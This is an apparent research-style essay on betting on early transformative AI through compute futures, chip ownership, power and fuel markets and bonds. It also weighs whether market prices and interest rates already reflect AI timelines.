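CME Group (2026) planned to start trading its contracts on computing power on 5 October, pending review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures. Exchanges may list only contracts that traders can't easily manipulate. In its August *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC noted that companies agree most chip rents privately and that a few large providers may have a lot of power over prices. It asked what would stop a provider from changing its advertised rate to move the index.

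*Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) reports that Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, told a CFTC advisory committee that the indexes were robust and that a long comment period was a mistake. Silicon Data draws on many neoclouds and on a sister company, the marketplace Compute Exchange. Wilson may well be right, but he co-founded Compute Exchange, and both DRW and CME's venture arm have invested in Silicon Data, so the CFTC has good reason to seek an opinion from someone without a financial stake.

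CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned why the review was taking so long when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, 2026). The CFTC accepted comments until 20 October (Baker Botts, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives*, 2026), and CME missed its launch date (Campbell, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). Three days after comments closed, Duffy said he hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, *CME on Track for Record Year*, 2026). By then the CFTC had received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). CME's website still listed the futures as pending in mid-November, and they had apparently not launched by early December.

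### What already trades

Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), CME's main US rival, has announced futures on an index from the data firm Ornn and separate futures on an index from the computing exchange NATIVX. Architect Financial Technologies is offering perpetual futures, which have no expiry date, on the rent of chips and memory, according to Trading Technologies. Commodity brokers were also preparing to offer private contracts in October (Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market*).

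Kalshi and its rival Polymarket offer contracts on chip rents, but the markets are tiny. By 27 July, Kalshi's contracts had traded $4.4 million in total and Polymarket's $285,000, whereas oil futures trade more than $70 billion a day (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market*). Kalshi's most popular August contract had drawn just over $100,000 (Webull). An earlier contract on Silicon Data's H100 index attracted 173 traders (Struct). By comparison, the economist Federico Bandi, whom the CFTC cites, estimates that the AI chips installed by the end of 2025 provide services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year.

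On 6 August a Kalshi user could pay 30 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if the average rental price of an H200, an H100 with more memory, exceeded $5 an hour that month. The payout would be the same whether the average was $5.01 or $50, so these contracts are a poor way to bet on a surge in demand unless the buyer can find one with a very high threshold and a very low price. Trading is also so thin that two days before a contract closes, its price is typically still about 10% away from the final figure. Roberts adds that a new futures market can fail, as one for California almonds did when it attracted too few speculators.

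### An hour that nobody can store

Oil traders can store oil, and this limits how far a futures price can rise above today's price:

futures price ≤ today's price × (1 + interest rate) + storage cost

If oil costs $70 a barrel, interest is 4% and a year's storage costs $4, the limit for a one-year future is $76.80. If the future traded at $85, a trader could buy a barrel, sell the future, wait a year and make $8.20 at almost no risk. Enough traders would do this to close the gap.

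Nobody can store computing time, because an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. The usual pricing rule for commodities therefore doesn't apply, as 杨 explains in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. The price of a future for next summer depends on what traders expect rents to be then, adjusted up or down for risk, and today's rent doesn't limit it.

A rise in rents isn't enough for a buyer to profit. Suppose the H100 rents for $2.75 an hour and a one-year future costs $3.50 because traders expect a shortage. If the rent rises to $3.20, the buyer loses $219. If the future had cost $2.20 because traders expected newer chips to reduce demand for the H100, and the rent had fallen only to $2.40, the buyer would have made $146. Kalshi's estimates of future rents, published in July, were roughly flat for the following year, and at flat prices a buyer does need rents to rise.

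The balance of buyers and sellers also affects the price. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, expects data-centre owners to sell futures to lock in their income and AI developers to buy them to cap their costs. If lenders force heavily indebted owners to hedge, sellers may outnumber buyers and have to accept a futures price below the rent they expect. A speculator who buys from them would then earn a little on average, even without special insight into AI.

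For someone who expects early transformative AI, one advantage of these futures over options and bonds is that they settle on what people pay for chips, so stock investors don't have to agree that it is close. If demand surges in month 20, the contract for month 20 pays. But the furthest contract is only three years away, so a surge in year four helps only if traders see it coming and bid up the contracts that the buyer still holds.

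### Would early AI raise the rent?

The case for buying is that if AI running on one H100 could do work for which companies pay people $50 an hour, they would pay far more than $2.75 an hour to rent the chip. A contract bought at $2.75 would make almost $34,500 if the rent rose to $50.

But the supply of chips is growing quickly too, and better software gets more work out of each one. A simple model shows how these forces combine:

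rent is proportional to (D ÷ N)^(1/e) × A^(1 − 1/e)

D is the demand for AI work, N is the number of chips and A is how much work a chip does in an hour. The elasticity, e, is roughly the percentage by which AI use rises when its price falls by 1%. The table shows how the rent changes when D, N or A doubles.

| What doubles | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for AI work at any given price | × 4 | × 2 | × 1.41 |
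| Number of chips | × 0.25 | × 0.5 | × 0.71 |
| Work done per chip, through better software | × 0.5 | no change | × 1.41 |

If demand for computing power and the number of chips both double, the rent on a chip stays the same. The world's AI computing capacity has been more than doubling every year, so demand has to grow at that pace to keep rents level. Better software makes AI cheaper, which lowers rents if people then use only a little more of it and raises them if people use much more. Someone who expects transformative AI presumably expects people to use much more, but nobody has a good estimate of how strongly use would respond to price in an economy where AI can do most jobs.

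New chips also add to the supply. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many calculations per second as an H100, and in August it rented for about 2.2 times as much. If Nvidia brought out a chip that did ten times the work of an H100 and rented for $10 an hour, few customers would pay more than about $1 an hour for the H100. The futures cover two named chips, so a buyer could lose money when newer chips come out, even if total spending on computing rises sharply.

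The H200 calculates no faster than the H100 but has more memory. In August it rented for $4.99, about 80% more than the H100, because AI models need a lot of memory and memory was scarce. A buyer of H100 futures could therefore correctly predict a shortage of computing power while most of the gain went to a chip with more memory.

### The H100 since 2023

The record up to early 2026 is discouraging for anyone who expects better AI to raise chip rental prices. During the shortage that followed ChatGPT, Nvidia's H100 chip at one point rented for around $8 an hour, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). Nvidia then made many more chips, dozens of new firms began renting them out, and by late 2024 some charged close to $2 an hour.

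| Date | Approximate H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $8 |
| Late 2024 | $2 to $3 |
| March 2026 | $1.70 |
| 25 May 2026 | $2.94 |
| Mid-August 2026 | $2.75 |

These prices come from different indexes and types of contract, and the $8 is closer to a large cloud company's list price than to a neocloud's. Even so, the rent fell by roughly three quarters over three years, while AI went from writing passable essays to doing long software projects by itself.

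The rent for an H100 then recovered quickly. In April, Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA H100 SXM compute by Apr 30, 2026* still offered bets on whether it would end the month above levels between $1.67 and $1.95. A month later the rent was a dollar higher. Armani takes the rise as a sign that demand was growing faster than the supply of chips and data centres. The rent for the older A100 rose too, so the cause wasn't a sudden preference for one model.

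Traders thought the shortage was unlikely to end in a crash. In August, Polymarket's prices implied a 65% chance that the B200's hourly rent would end the year below $6, slightly under its level at the time, but only a 5% chance that it would fall below $3.50. These odds are a rough guide at best, because there is so little money in the markets.

The recovery is decent evidence that chip rents can rise when AI use surges. But a buyer who had started in 2023, expecting AI to improve as fast as it did, would have profited only if futures prices had already reflected a steep fall in rents.

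### Owning the chips

A chip has no expiry date and never gets a margin call, so an investor could buy some and rent them out. Suppose an H100 costs $30,000 with its share of a server, about what buyers paid in 2023 and 2024. It uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, which comes to $980 a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Another $1,500 or so pays for space, network connections and repairs. If customers rent the chip 70% of the time, the owner's result after three years might look like this:

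| Hourly rent | Resale price | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $5.50 throughout | $20,000 | $83,700 |
| $2.75 throughout | $12,000 | $25,100 |
| $2.00, then $1.50, then $1.10 | $4,000 | −$5,200 |

The owner of a $30,000 chip would earn more than 80% if rents stayed flat. That return would attract buyers until chip prices rose or rents fell, so the $30,000 price makes sense only if most buyers expect rents to fall. Like the buyer of a futures contract, the owner profits when rents turn out higher than others expected.

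A chip's resale value depends on how fast it becomes obsolete. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. Some investors think two or three years is more realistic for AI chips. But Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and customers were paying more for it in August 2026 than in March, which is evidence against such a short life. Old chips have also become easier to sell, because Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for them in July 2026.

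H100s for data centres usually come in servers of eight, which draw around ten kilowatts and are too loud and hot for a home. A small investor who buys one therefore needs a hosting company to run it and find customers, and may lose money if that company fails.

An investor can also lease a chip long-term instead of buying it. According to LeoDex, one-year contracts for an H100 cost about $2.35 an hour in March 2026. If the provider allowed subletting, someone who signed one and sublet the chip at $2.75 would have earned 40 cents an hour, or about $3,500 over a fully booked year. If rents had kept falling, they would still have owed $2.35 every hour.

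### Power is cheap for those who have it

An H100 that draws 1.4 kilowatts uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour and earns $2.75 an hour. If electricity became ten times as expensive, the owner could pay the $1.10 an hour and keep the chip running. Few other customers could afford that increase, so AI companies can outbid nearly all of them for electricity, including factories and households.

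Electricity supply responds slowly to demand, much more slowly than a chip factory can increase output. A new power plant in the United States typically starts up about five years after requesting a grid connection. Makers of large gas turbines have several years of orders to fill, and large transformers can take two years or more to arrive. A long transmission line often takes a decade because of permits and lawsuits.

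Electricity is a weaker bet on early AI than it first appears, because AI is only one of many users and the value of the contracts a bettor can buy often depends more on other factors.

Power futures are the obvious way to bet on electricity prices. Nodal Exchange's *Exhibit A Power Contract Specifications Futures Dailies* lists a contract for one megawatt during the 16 busiest hours of a day at a trading hub in Ohio. A buyer who pays $60 per megawatt-hour makes $480 if the price turns out to be $90. Electricity is almost as hard to store in bulk as computing time, so a hot afternoon can raise the price tenfold without affecting next year's futures. A bet on AI needs contracts for several years ahead, which exchanges list but which trade much less.

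The price of natural gas often affects these futures more than AI does. The most expensive plant that has to run usually sets the price of power, and in much of the United States that plant burns gas. A typical gas plant needs about 7 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour. If gas falls by $2 per MMBtu, power falls by about $14 per megawatt-hour, which could cancel the effect of many new data centres on the power price.

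### Payments for being available

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. The region includes northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. Besides buying electricity, PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to promise to be available in a given year. The price is per megawatt per day, and it jumped when data centres began to use up the spare supply. The table shows the price for most of the region.

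| Year of supply (from June) | Auction | Price per megawatt-day | Yearly income per 1,000 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 2021 | $50.00 | $18 million |
| 2023/24 | June 2022 | $34.13 | $12 million |
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | $28.92 | $11 million |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | $99 million |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | $120 million |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | $122 million |

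PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the July 2024 auction's $14.7 billion cost to data centres, most of them not yet built. Plant closures and stricter rules on how much capacity gas plant owners could claim also raised the cost. These payments rose more than elevenfold while the H100's rent was falling, so they have tracked the growth of AI far better than the rent did.

But that increase soon drew political opposition. Household bills went up, and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint against PJM. In a settlement, PJM agreed to cap the price at about $325, with small adjustments, for two auctions, and both ended at the cap. Without it, the price would have been about $389 in the first auction and $530 in the second, in December 2025, when the cap reduced plant owners' payments by more than a third. PJM was still about 6,600 megawatts short of its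 target. In January 2026 the White House and several governors called for the cap to continue for two more auctions, and for technology companies to pay for new plants through a special auction.

A cap like this is most likely when the bettor is most right about AI's demand for power. If AI needs so much power that prices triple, voters will notice, and regulators have many ways to hold prices down or make data centres pay separately. Outsiders also can't take part in the auction without a power plant or something similar to offer. Most would have to buy shares in a power company, whose value also depends on its debts, its other plants and sometimes long contracts at old prices.

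### Gas and uranium

Natural gas is much easier to trade. ICE (2026) lists a future on 2,500 MMBtu of gas, worth $10,000 at $4 per MMBtu, for months up to 13 years ahead. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2033 can therefore buy a contract for that year, though few people trade the distant ones.

Gas futures are mostly a bet on winter weather, drilling and exports, because AI's effect on gas is modest. If gas plants supplied 50 gigawatts of new data centres around the clock, they would burn about 8 billion cubic feet a day, or roughly 7% of US production. Drillers can add that much within a few years, and exports of liquefied gas already take about twice as much. Weather can have a far larger effect in a week. In January 2026 a winter storm pushed the nearest futures contract from about $3 to more than $7, and by mid-February it was back near $3.

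Uranium is an even more indirect bet, which anyone can make by buying shares in a listed fund that stores it. Technology companies have signed deals to restart closed reactors and build new ones, but a large reactor needs only about 450,000 pounds of uranium a year, worth about $36 million at $80 a pound. Restarting ten would raise world demand by about 2.5%, and new reactors take most of a decade to build.

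The price of uranium has still swung widely. It was about $50 a pound in early 2023 and passed $100 in January 2024, after the largest producer, in Kazakhstan, warned of lower output. It then fell to about $64 in March 2025, a loss of well over a third during a year of rapid AI progress and record spending on data centres, before passing $100 again in January 2026. Reactor owners need the fuel whatever it costs, so small changes in supply have a big effect on the price. But uranium can be stored for years, so its holder faces no expiry date.

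### A place to plug in

The scarcest resource may be a site that already has a large grid connection. One megawatt can run about 700 H100s. At $2.75 an hour each and 70% use, they bring in almost $12 million a year, while a year of electricity costs roughly half a million dollars at $60 per megawatt-hour. Someone with $21 million of chips and no site to run them would pay a lot to start a year earlier. This is why Bitcoin miners have been able to rent out their sites on long leases.

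AI demand affects the value of such a site much more directly than it affects the price of gas or uranium. The value also depends on what regulators and lawmakers allow. In March 2024 Amazon paid $650 million for a data-centre campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, planning to take power straight from the plant. That November federal regulators rejected an agreement that would have increased the supply, partly because other customers might have had to pay more for the grid. Amazon and the plant's owner later agreed to send the power over the grid instead. In Texas, a 2025 law lets the grid operator cut off large new data centres in an emergency.

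Some of the apparent power shortage isn't real, because developers often request grid connections in several places for a single data centre that they may never build. In Ohio, the utility AEP had requests for about 30 gigawatts. These fell to about 13 gigawatts after regulators made new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they don't use it. An investor who had bought land in Ohio based on the first figure would have greatly overestimated the competition for it.

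Power companies have overbuilt before. Around 2000, many people expected the internet to use enormous amounts of electricity, and over the next few years US developers built roughly 200 gigawatts of gas plants. The internet did change the economy, but electricity demand grew slowly. The power producers Mirant and NRG went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine in 2005.

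## Do markets already price early AI?

A correct forecast about AI earns an investor nothing extra if the price already includes it. This objection applies to every position described so far. Banks and hedge funds have more money and better data than an amateur investor who reads about AI timelines, and their job is to find mistakes in prices. If early AI were likely and they could profit from it, they would presumably have bought chip shares and sold long-dated bonds until there was nothing left to gain.

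In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow and two colleagues argued that long-term real interest rates were far below the level that short AI timelines would imply. So either transformative AI is a long way off, or investors are badly wrong and somebody could make a lot of money from their mistake. They lean towards the first explanation, though they think today's price is almost certainly wrong and that nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low.

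Share prices can contain information that hasn't been published. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they seem to have reflected which manufacturer was responsible before anyone had published a finding. In 1954, after the US announced its hydrogen bomb tests, the shares of lithium producers rose by 461%. The economist Armen Alchian worked out from this that the bombs contained lithium, which was secret, and his employer, the RAND think tank, suppressed his paper on it.

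Both stories concern something that had already happened. Some people knew the answer, and traders only had to choose between a handful of companies or metals. But nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, including people inside the AI labs.

Short sellers could not capture all of the $1 trillion that Chow and colleagues see at stake in Treasuries. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, with an average duration of about 4, so a three-point rise in yields would cut their value by 12%, or $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years left account for slightly over half of that loss. But the loss is spread across everyone who owns the bonds, while a short seller gains only on bonds sold at the old price. Heavy selling would push the price down before the seller had finished.

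### How far should prices change a forecast?

Suppose someone puts the chance of early AI at 50% and then notices that prices look ordinary. How much this should change their mind depends on how likely prices would be to look ordinary even if AI were on its way. Call that chance m, for "missed", and call the original estimate p. If prices look ordinary 95% of the time when AI isn't near, Bayes' rule gives:

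new estimate = p × m ÷ [p × m + (1 − p) × 0.95]

| Chance that investors would miss early AI (m) | New estimate, starting from 50% | New estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 25% | 21% | 6% |
| 50% | 34% | 12% |
| 90% | 49% | 19% |

Someone who starts with a 50% probability of early transformative AI should lower it to 5% if they think investors hardly ever miss anything this big, and they probably shouldn't bet. If they think investors would almost certainly miss it, they can mostly ignore prices. Most replies to Chow and colleagues amount to reasons to think that m, the chance that investors would miss it, is high.

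### An estimate below 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make the same inference in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance at between 10% and 45%. The paper considers AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, with enough chips and robots to do it on a large scale. It estimates the chances of ten necessary steps, from 16% for cheap enough computation to 95% for avoiding a severe depression, and multiplies them to get 0.4%. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders look for confirmation in market prices from May 2023.

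That appendix calls a one-year real interest rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with such AI arriving in the next 20 years, but a one-year loan ends long before 2043, so the 30-year rate of 1.6% is better evidence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves give public markets little weight, because investors had been poor at predicting the effects of computers, the internet and mobile phones.

They put more trust in people who know the AI companies from inside. Alphabet, Google's parent, had $115 billion in cash and could easily have hired many more AI researchers, but chose not to. And investors had just valued Anthropic at about $4 billion. If transformative AI were worth $100 trillion a year, and Anthropic had a 10% chance of capturing 10% of that for ten years, the company should have been worth:

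$100 trillion × 10% × 10% × 10 = $10 trillion

The calculation doesn't discount the future payoff. Investors in a young company might want a return of 20% a year, and at that rate $10 trillion in 15 years is worth about $650 billion today. That is still far above $4 billion, so either the investors thought success very unlikely or they weren't valuing the company this way.

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it was worth $1.5 trillion, more than 350 times its 2023 value, and Alphabet and its rivals now spend enormous sums on AI. If the 2023 figures were evidence against early AI, these are evidence for it. Neither inference seems very reliable. Anthropic had $16.2 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, so investors can justify a high price by expecting its sales to keep growing, without expecting the economy to become ten times as large.

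### Do traders think about it at all?

One reply is that prices reflect only what traders have thought about. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post wrote that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". On this view, low interest rates provide no evidence about transformative AI.

Another commenter, who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund, largely confirmed this. He or she said nobody in that market was talking about AI causing a huge rise in growth, and traders there seldom priced in even known events more than a year or two ahead. Others doubted that so few traders had considered the possibility, pointing out that the investment firm SoftBank had justified its spending with something like a forecast of transformative AI, and that plenty of people at Jane Street read LessWrong.

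The three authors answered that anybody who hopes to beat the market believes that others have missed something. If "nobody has thought of this" were a good reason not to bet, it would rule out every such trade. That is a fair answer to people who refuse to bet, but it doesn't make market prices good evidence about AI. If traders haven't thought about AI, nobody can infer from prices whether it is coming, even if a bettor could profit from the traders' ignorance.

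Halperin, one of the three, added that the best-informed traders do the most to set prices because they have the most to gain. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that they had enough money to do this. He argued that even investors with $1 trillion could buy only a small part of the chip, cloud and AI industries, and that everyone else would happily sell to them once prices rose.

Shulman's objection gets support from a rule of thumb in the original post, that a price is roughly an average of investors' opinions weighted by their wealth. If people with 2% of the money think a share is worth $300 and everyone else thinks it's worth $100, the price is:

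0.02 × $300 + 0.98 × $100 = $104

The price could rise much further if other investors noticed the buying and concluded that the buyers knew something, though in 2023 most would probably have thought the buyers were eccentric.

By late 2026, some people in finance had begun to think about AI and interest rates. PIMCO and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis have both written about the subject, and Aschenbrenner managed billions of dollars based on an explicit forecast of superintelligence. But much of the published work is about data-centre debt, productivity and inequality. A bond trader may have carefully estimated how much Meta will borrow next year without ever estimating the chance of 30% economic growth or extinction.

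### A bet that pays when money is useless

Another reply, the forum post *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, accepts that some traders see early AI coming but argues that they still have no reason to correct interest rates. It describes a machine that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives, when its owner will be either dead or so rich that $100 makes no difference. Nobody would want to own the machine on the last day, so nobody would buy it the day before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the machine is worthless today, even to someone who knows exactly when AI will arrive.

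A short position in bonds might pay off years earlier, because it gains value when yields rise. But according to the post, yields will rise only if tens of millions of people save less. A few well-informed investors can't spend enough on themselves to move yields, because households and companies worldwide save at least a quarter of everything the economy produces.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone, argued that traders act early because they expect to be paid once everybody agrees on what happened. If AI kills everyone, that moment never comes, so a professional who bets on it can't benefit from being right and gets fired for being wrong. A commenter on the companion post about share prices by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that an analyst can earn a bonus for picking the right shares, but no client pays an analyst to find out whether the chance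 of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

This argument works well for short sellers but less well for people who already own bonds. Suppose somebody has a 30-year bond with a 4.5% coupon, worth $100, and is sure that money will be useless after ten years. To this person, the first ten years of coupons are worth about $36 today and the rest of the bond is worth nothing. Selling the bond brings in $100 to spend while money is still useful, and the seller doesn't need anyone else to change their mind later. So owners who expect early AI have a reason to sell now, which would push bond prices down.

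People who expect early transformative AI own few of the bonds. If they held a thousandth of the $17 trillion, selling all $17 billion would barely move prices. A pension fund manager can't spend the fund's money on themselves, and regulators require many banks and insurers to hold government debt whatever their managers think about AI.

Money also seems likely to keep some of its use after transformative AI. Shulman knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it, mostly through AI shares but also through cheap 30-year mortgages. They thought property rights might well survive and wealth would still buy influence or do good. A catastrophe might not come overnight either. One commenter thought it more likely that growth and danger would both increase visibly for a while first, which would give interest rates time to move.

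### Limits to arbitrage

Traders who see a mistake in a price may also lack the money to correct it. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, built a model of professionals who invest other people's money. Their clients can't tell a good trade that has temporarily gone wrong from a bad one, so they judge by results and withdraw money after losses:

money left = starting money − a × trading loss

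If a is 1, clients leave their money in and the fund shrinks only by the amount it loses. If a is 3, they withdraw two more dollars for every dollar lost. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into a share that is worth $100 but costs $80, and the price then falls to $60. The fund loses $25 million, and if a is 3, clients withdraw another $50 million. The potential gain has risen from 25% to 67%, but the fund has only $25 million left. It also has to sell shares to pay its clients, which lowers the price further. A manager who foresees this buys less at $80, so the mispricing can last even if every professional has spotted it.

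Situational Awareness's forced sale in July 2026 went much the same way, except that the demands came from lenders.

Chow and colleagues accept that limits to arbitrage could explain a market failure, but point out that few markets work better than the one for government bonds. Yet even there, Fleckenstein, Longstaff and Lustig found that an ordinary Treasury had sometimes cost over $20 more per $100 than a package of inflation-protected bonds and swaps with exactly the same payments. Both sides of that trade paid out on known dates, so a patient trader knew when the price gap would close, whereas a bet on early AI has no such date.

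This reply explains how a wrong price could persist, but it isn't evidence that the price is wrong. It would apply just as well to AI shares that were far too expensive. It also barely applies to someone who buys ordinary shares with their own savings, because no client or lender can force them to sell.

### Pricing the profits and ignoring the extremes

Investors might be quite good at forecasting AI companies' sales over the next few years but give no thought to more extreme outcomes, such as extinction or explosive growth. Prices would then respond to every quarterly report while containing almost no information about those outcomes.

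A share price alone can't show whether markets already expect early transformative AI. Three investors could all think $100 is a fair price for the same share, but for different reasons. The first rules out transformative AI, but sees a 20% chance of an AI boom that would make the share worth $180, and expects it to be worth $80 with ordinary growth. The second sees a 10% chance of transformative AI that would make the share worth $280, and also expects $80 with ordinary growth. The third thinks transformative AI is 50% likely and would leave shareholders with nothing, but that the share is worth $200 otherwise.

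One reader of the post on share prices suggested comparing AI companies with other companies, which removes some of the effect of interest rates. But the reader added that nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth if investors had no hopes for AI. Chow and colleagues prefer real interest rates because high share prices could only reflect AI that goes well, while in their theory rates rise whether AI goes well or kills everyone.

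Option prices give more information about extreme outcomes than share prices do, because each strike has its own price. In January 2025, they implied about a 2% chance that the S&P 500 would roughly double by the end of 2028. This suggests that investors gave little weight to an AI boom, but index options don't measure the chance that AI transforms the economy without benefiting listed companies.

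### What would the right price be?

Showing that a price is wrong requires a model of what it should be. If the price differs from the model, either the market or the model could be wrong, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which. The economist Eugene Fama described this joint-hypothesis problem in 1970. Low interest rates could therefore mean that AI is far off, that investors are wrong, or that the theory linking AI to interest rates is wrong. Economists have given several reasons the theory might fail. For example, anxious workers might save more, which would push rates down.

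Chow and colleagues' model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, but the actual rate was 1.6%. Taken literally, the actual rate implied a negative probability of transformative AI. They mention this problem and reply that simple models like theirs are known to give rates that are too high, and that how much AI changes the modelled rate is more informative than the rate itself.

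By 2 December 2026 the 30-year real yield had reached 3.28%. Their figures then allow at least three readings.

| Assumption | Implied chance of transformative AI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| The model is right that the rate without AI is 2.8% | About 10% |
| The January 2023 rate of 1.42% reflected no AI, and AI explains the whole rise since | About 30% |
| War, deficits and monetary policy explain the rise | Close to zero |

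Their comparison of past real rates with later growth gives yet another answer. They used it to predict US growth of 2.6% a year from a ten-year real rate of 1.6%, and British growth of 0.7% from a rate of −0.2%. Extending a straight line through those two points to the December 2026 rate of 2.91% gives growth of about 4% a year for a decade. That result is a good reason to heed their warning against taking the line seriously.

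*AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* probably goes too far in its title. A commenter on the paper observes that an extra dollar still matters less as people get richer, although new goods have weakened this effect. If so, low rates are still some evidence against early AI, and the disagreement is over how much.

### Were the winners right?

AI investors have made a lot of money since 2023, and some take this as proof that the market was wrong. Nvidia was worth $746 billion in May 2023, or 173 times its yearly earnings, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. That was about $30 a share, adjusted for a later split. By January 2025 the price was $147, almost five times as much.

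Some of that gain may be ordinary compensation for risk. The usual way to check is the capital asset pricing model:

expected return = interest rate + β × (market return − interest rate)

β (beta) measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market. From May 2023 to December 2026 the S&P 500 returned about 19% a year with dividends, while short-term Treasury bills paid about 4.5%. A share with a β of 2, roughly Nvidia's, should have returned 33.5% a year, turning $100 into about $280. In fact, $100 in Nvidia grew to roughly $490. Risk therefore explains a good part of the gain but not all of it, if this model is right, which is the joint-hypothesis problem again. Chen's model instead implies that people should accept a lower return on AI shares if they buy them as insurance against losing their income.

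Luck is harder to rule out, since Nvidia was chosen for this example only because it went up. Suppose 500 people each recommend one bold trade, and each trade has a 2% chance of returning tenfold by luck. About ten of them will seem to have predicted the market, and readers will hear much more from those ten than from the other 490. *Dissolving the "Is the Efficient Market Hypothesis Dead?" Question* lists "I made a bet and I made money" among the usual reasons people give for declaring the hypothesis dead. It suggests asking how efficient a market is, since no market is perfectly efficient or completely inefficient.

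The economist Scott Sumner has much the same attitude to people who foresaw a crisis, answering "Good for them!" in *The EMH; reply to my critics*. The post also quotes Adam Ozimek, who noted that critics of efficient markets use two arguments that can't both be true. Some say that people reliably profit from the market's mistakes, and others that the mistakes last because nobody can reliably profit from them. People who bet on AI sometimes make both arguments, saying that interest rates are low because nobody can profit from them being low, and then citing their own profits as proof of insight.

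The fairest test uses trades that people proposed in public before anyone knew the results. Chow and colleagues' bond trade made money, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. lc's options did slightly worse than the funds they were based on, using an estimate of what a reader would have paid for the options. Aschenbrenner's fund made its early investors a great deal of money, but it borrowed heavily and the market was rising.

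Overall, this is moderately good evidence that in 2023 and 2024 investors underestimated how much AI hardware would earn, but very weak evidence that they underestimated the chance of transformative AI, which has not arrived. Investors also seem to have since corrected much of their mistake about hardware. Nvidia's shares cost about as much in early December 2026 as in January 2025.

Markets can also price shares too high. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, thinks that social media and years of low interest rates have made share prices less accurate, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Cliff Asness Believes Markets Are Getting Dumber* (2025). Inaccurate prices can send money to companies that don't deserve it. An investor who agrees with Asness has a reason to distrust the price of AI shares, but that price might be too high rather than too low.

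### Who is on the other side?

"The market is wrong about AI" is too vague to bet on, because each position has a different counterparty with different reasons for trading.

| Position | Who is usually on the other side | What the bettor must judge better |
|---|---|---|
| Private shares | A company raising money, or a shareholder who needs cash | What one company will be worth, often against a seller who knows it better |
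| Long-dated calls | Dealers who hedge, and shareholders who want extra income | The chance of a very large rise before the last day |
| Shares bought with borrowed money | Other shareholders, while the lender takes no view | Whether the price is too low, and how far it could fall first |
| Short position in long bonds | Pension funds, insurers and savers | Whether others will come to expect early AI, what that will do to yields, and when |
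| Futures on chip rents | Data-centre owners who want a steady income | Whether demand will outgrow the supply of chips by a given month |

A buyer of private shares may have an advantage without any special knowledge of AI if they have cash when an owner has to sell, as the buyers of FTX's Anthropic stake did in 2024. In a normal funding round, the company knows its own plans and accounts far better than the buyer does, so a low price should worry the buyer a little.

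Dealers who hedge the calls they sell may have no opinion on AI, but they can misjudge the size and speed of price movements. A buyer who is more optimistic than the dealer about AI in 2030 can still lose money on a call that expires in 2028.

Of these, bonds are the easiest to imagine being mispriced, because many buyers have to own them and aren't trying to forecast growth. But those buyers may keep buying at the same price for years, which is a problem for a short seller. The seller also has to predict how yields will react, which is hard even for someone who foresees the event. Yudkowsky gives the example of Covid-19. Someone who saw the pandemic coming might have guessed that share prices would swing wildly, but hardly anyone predicted a crash, then an even steeper recovery, then the highest inflation in decades.

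Suppose a software engineer thinks there is a 50% chance of early AI. If it is coming, the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that other investors will realise this at least a year ahead, and if they do, a 60% chance that yields will rise by at least two percentage points. The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15%. Working with AI every day may be a good reason to trust the engineer's first estimate, but it doesn't help with the other two, which a bond trader who has never thought about superintelligence could easily estimate better.

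## Could a winning bet be collected and spent?

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front in a bet on whether AI would end the world. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans don't control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. By late 2026 US consumer prices had risen by almost 40% since the bet began, which raised the debt to about $280.

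Money that doubles in 13 years grows at this yearly rate:

2^(1/13) − 1 = 5.5%

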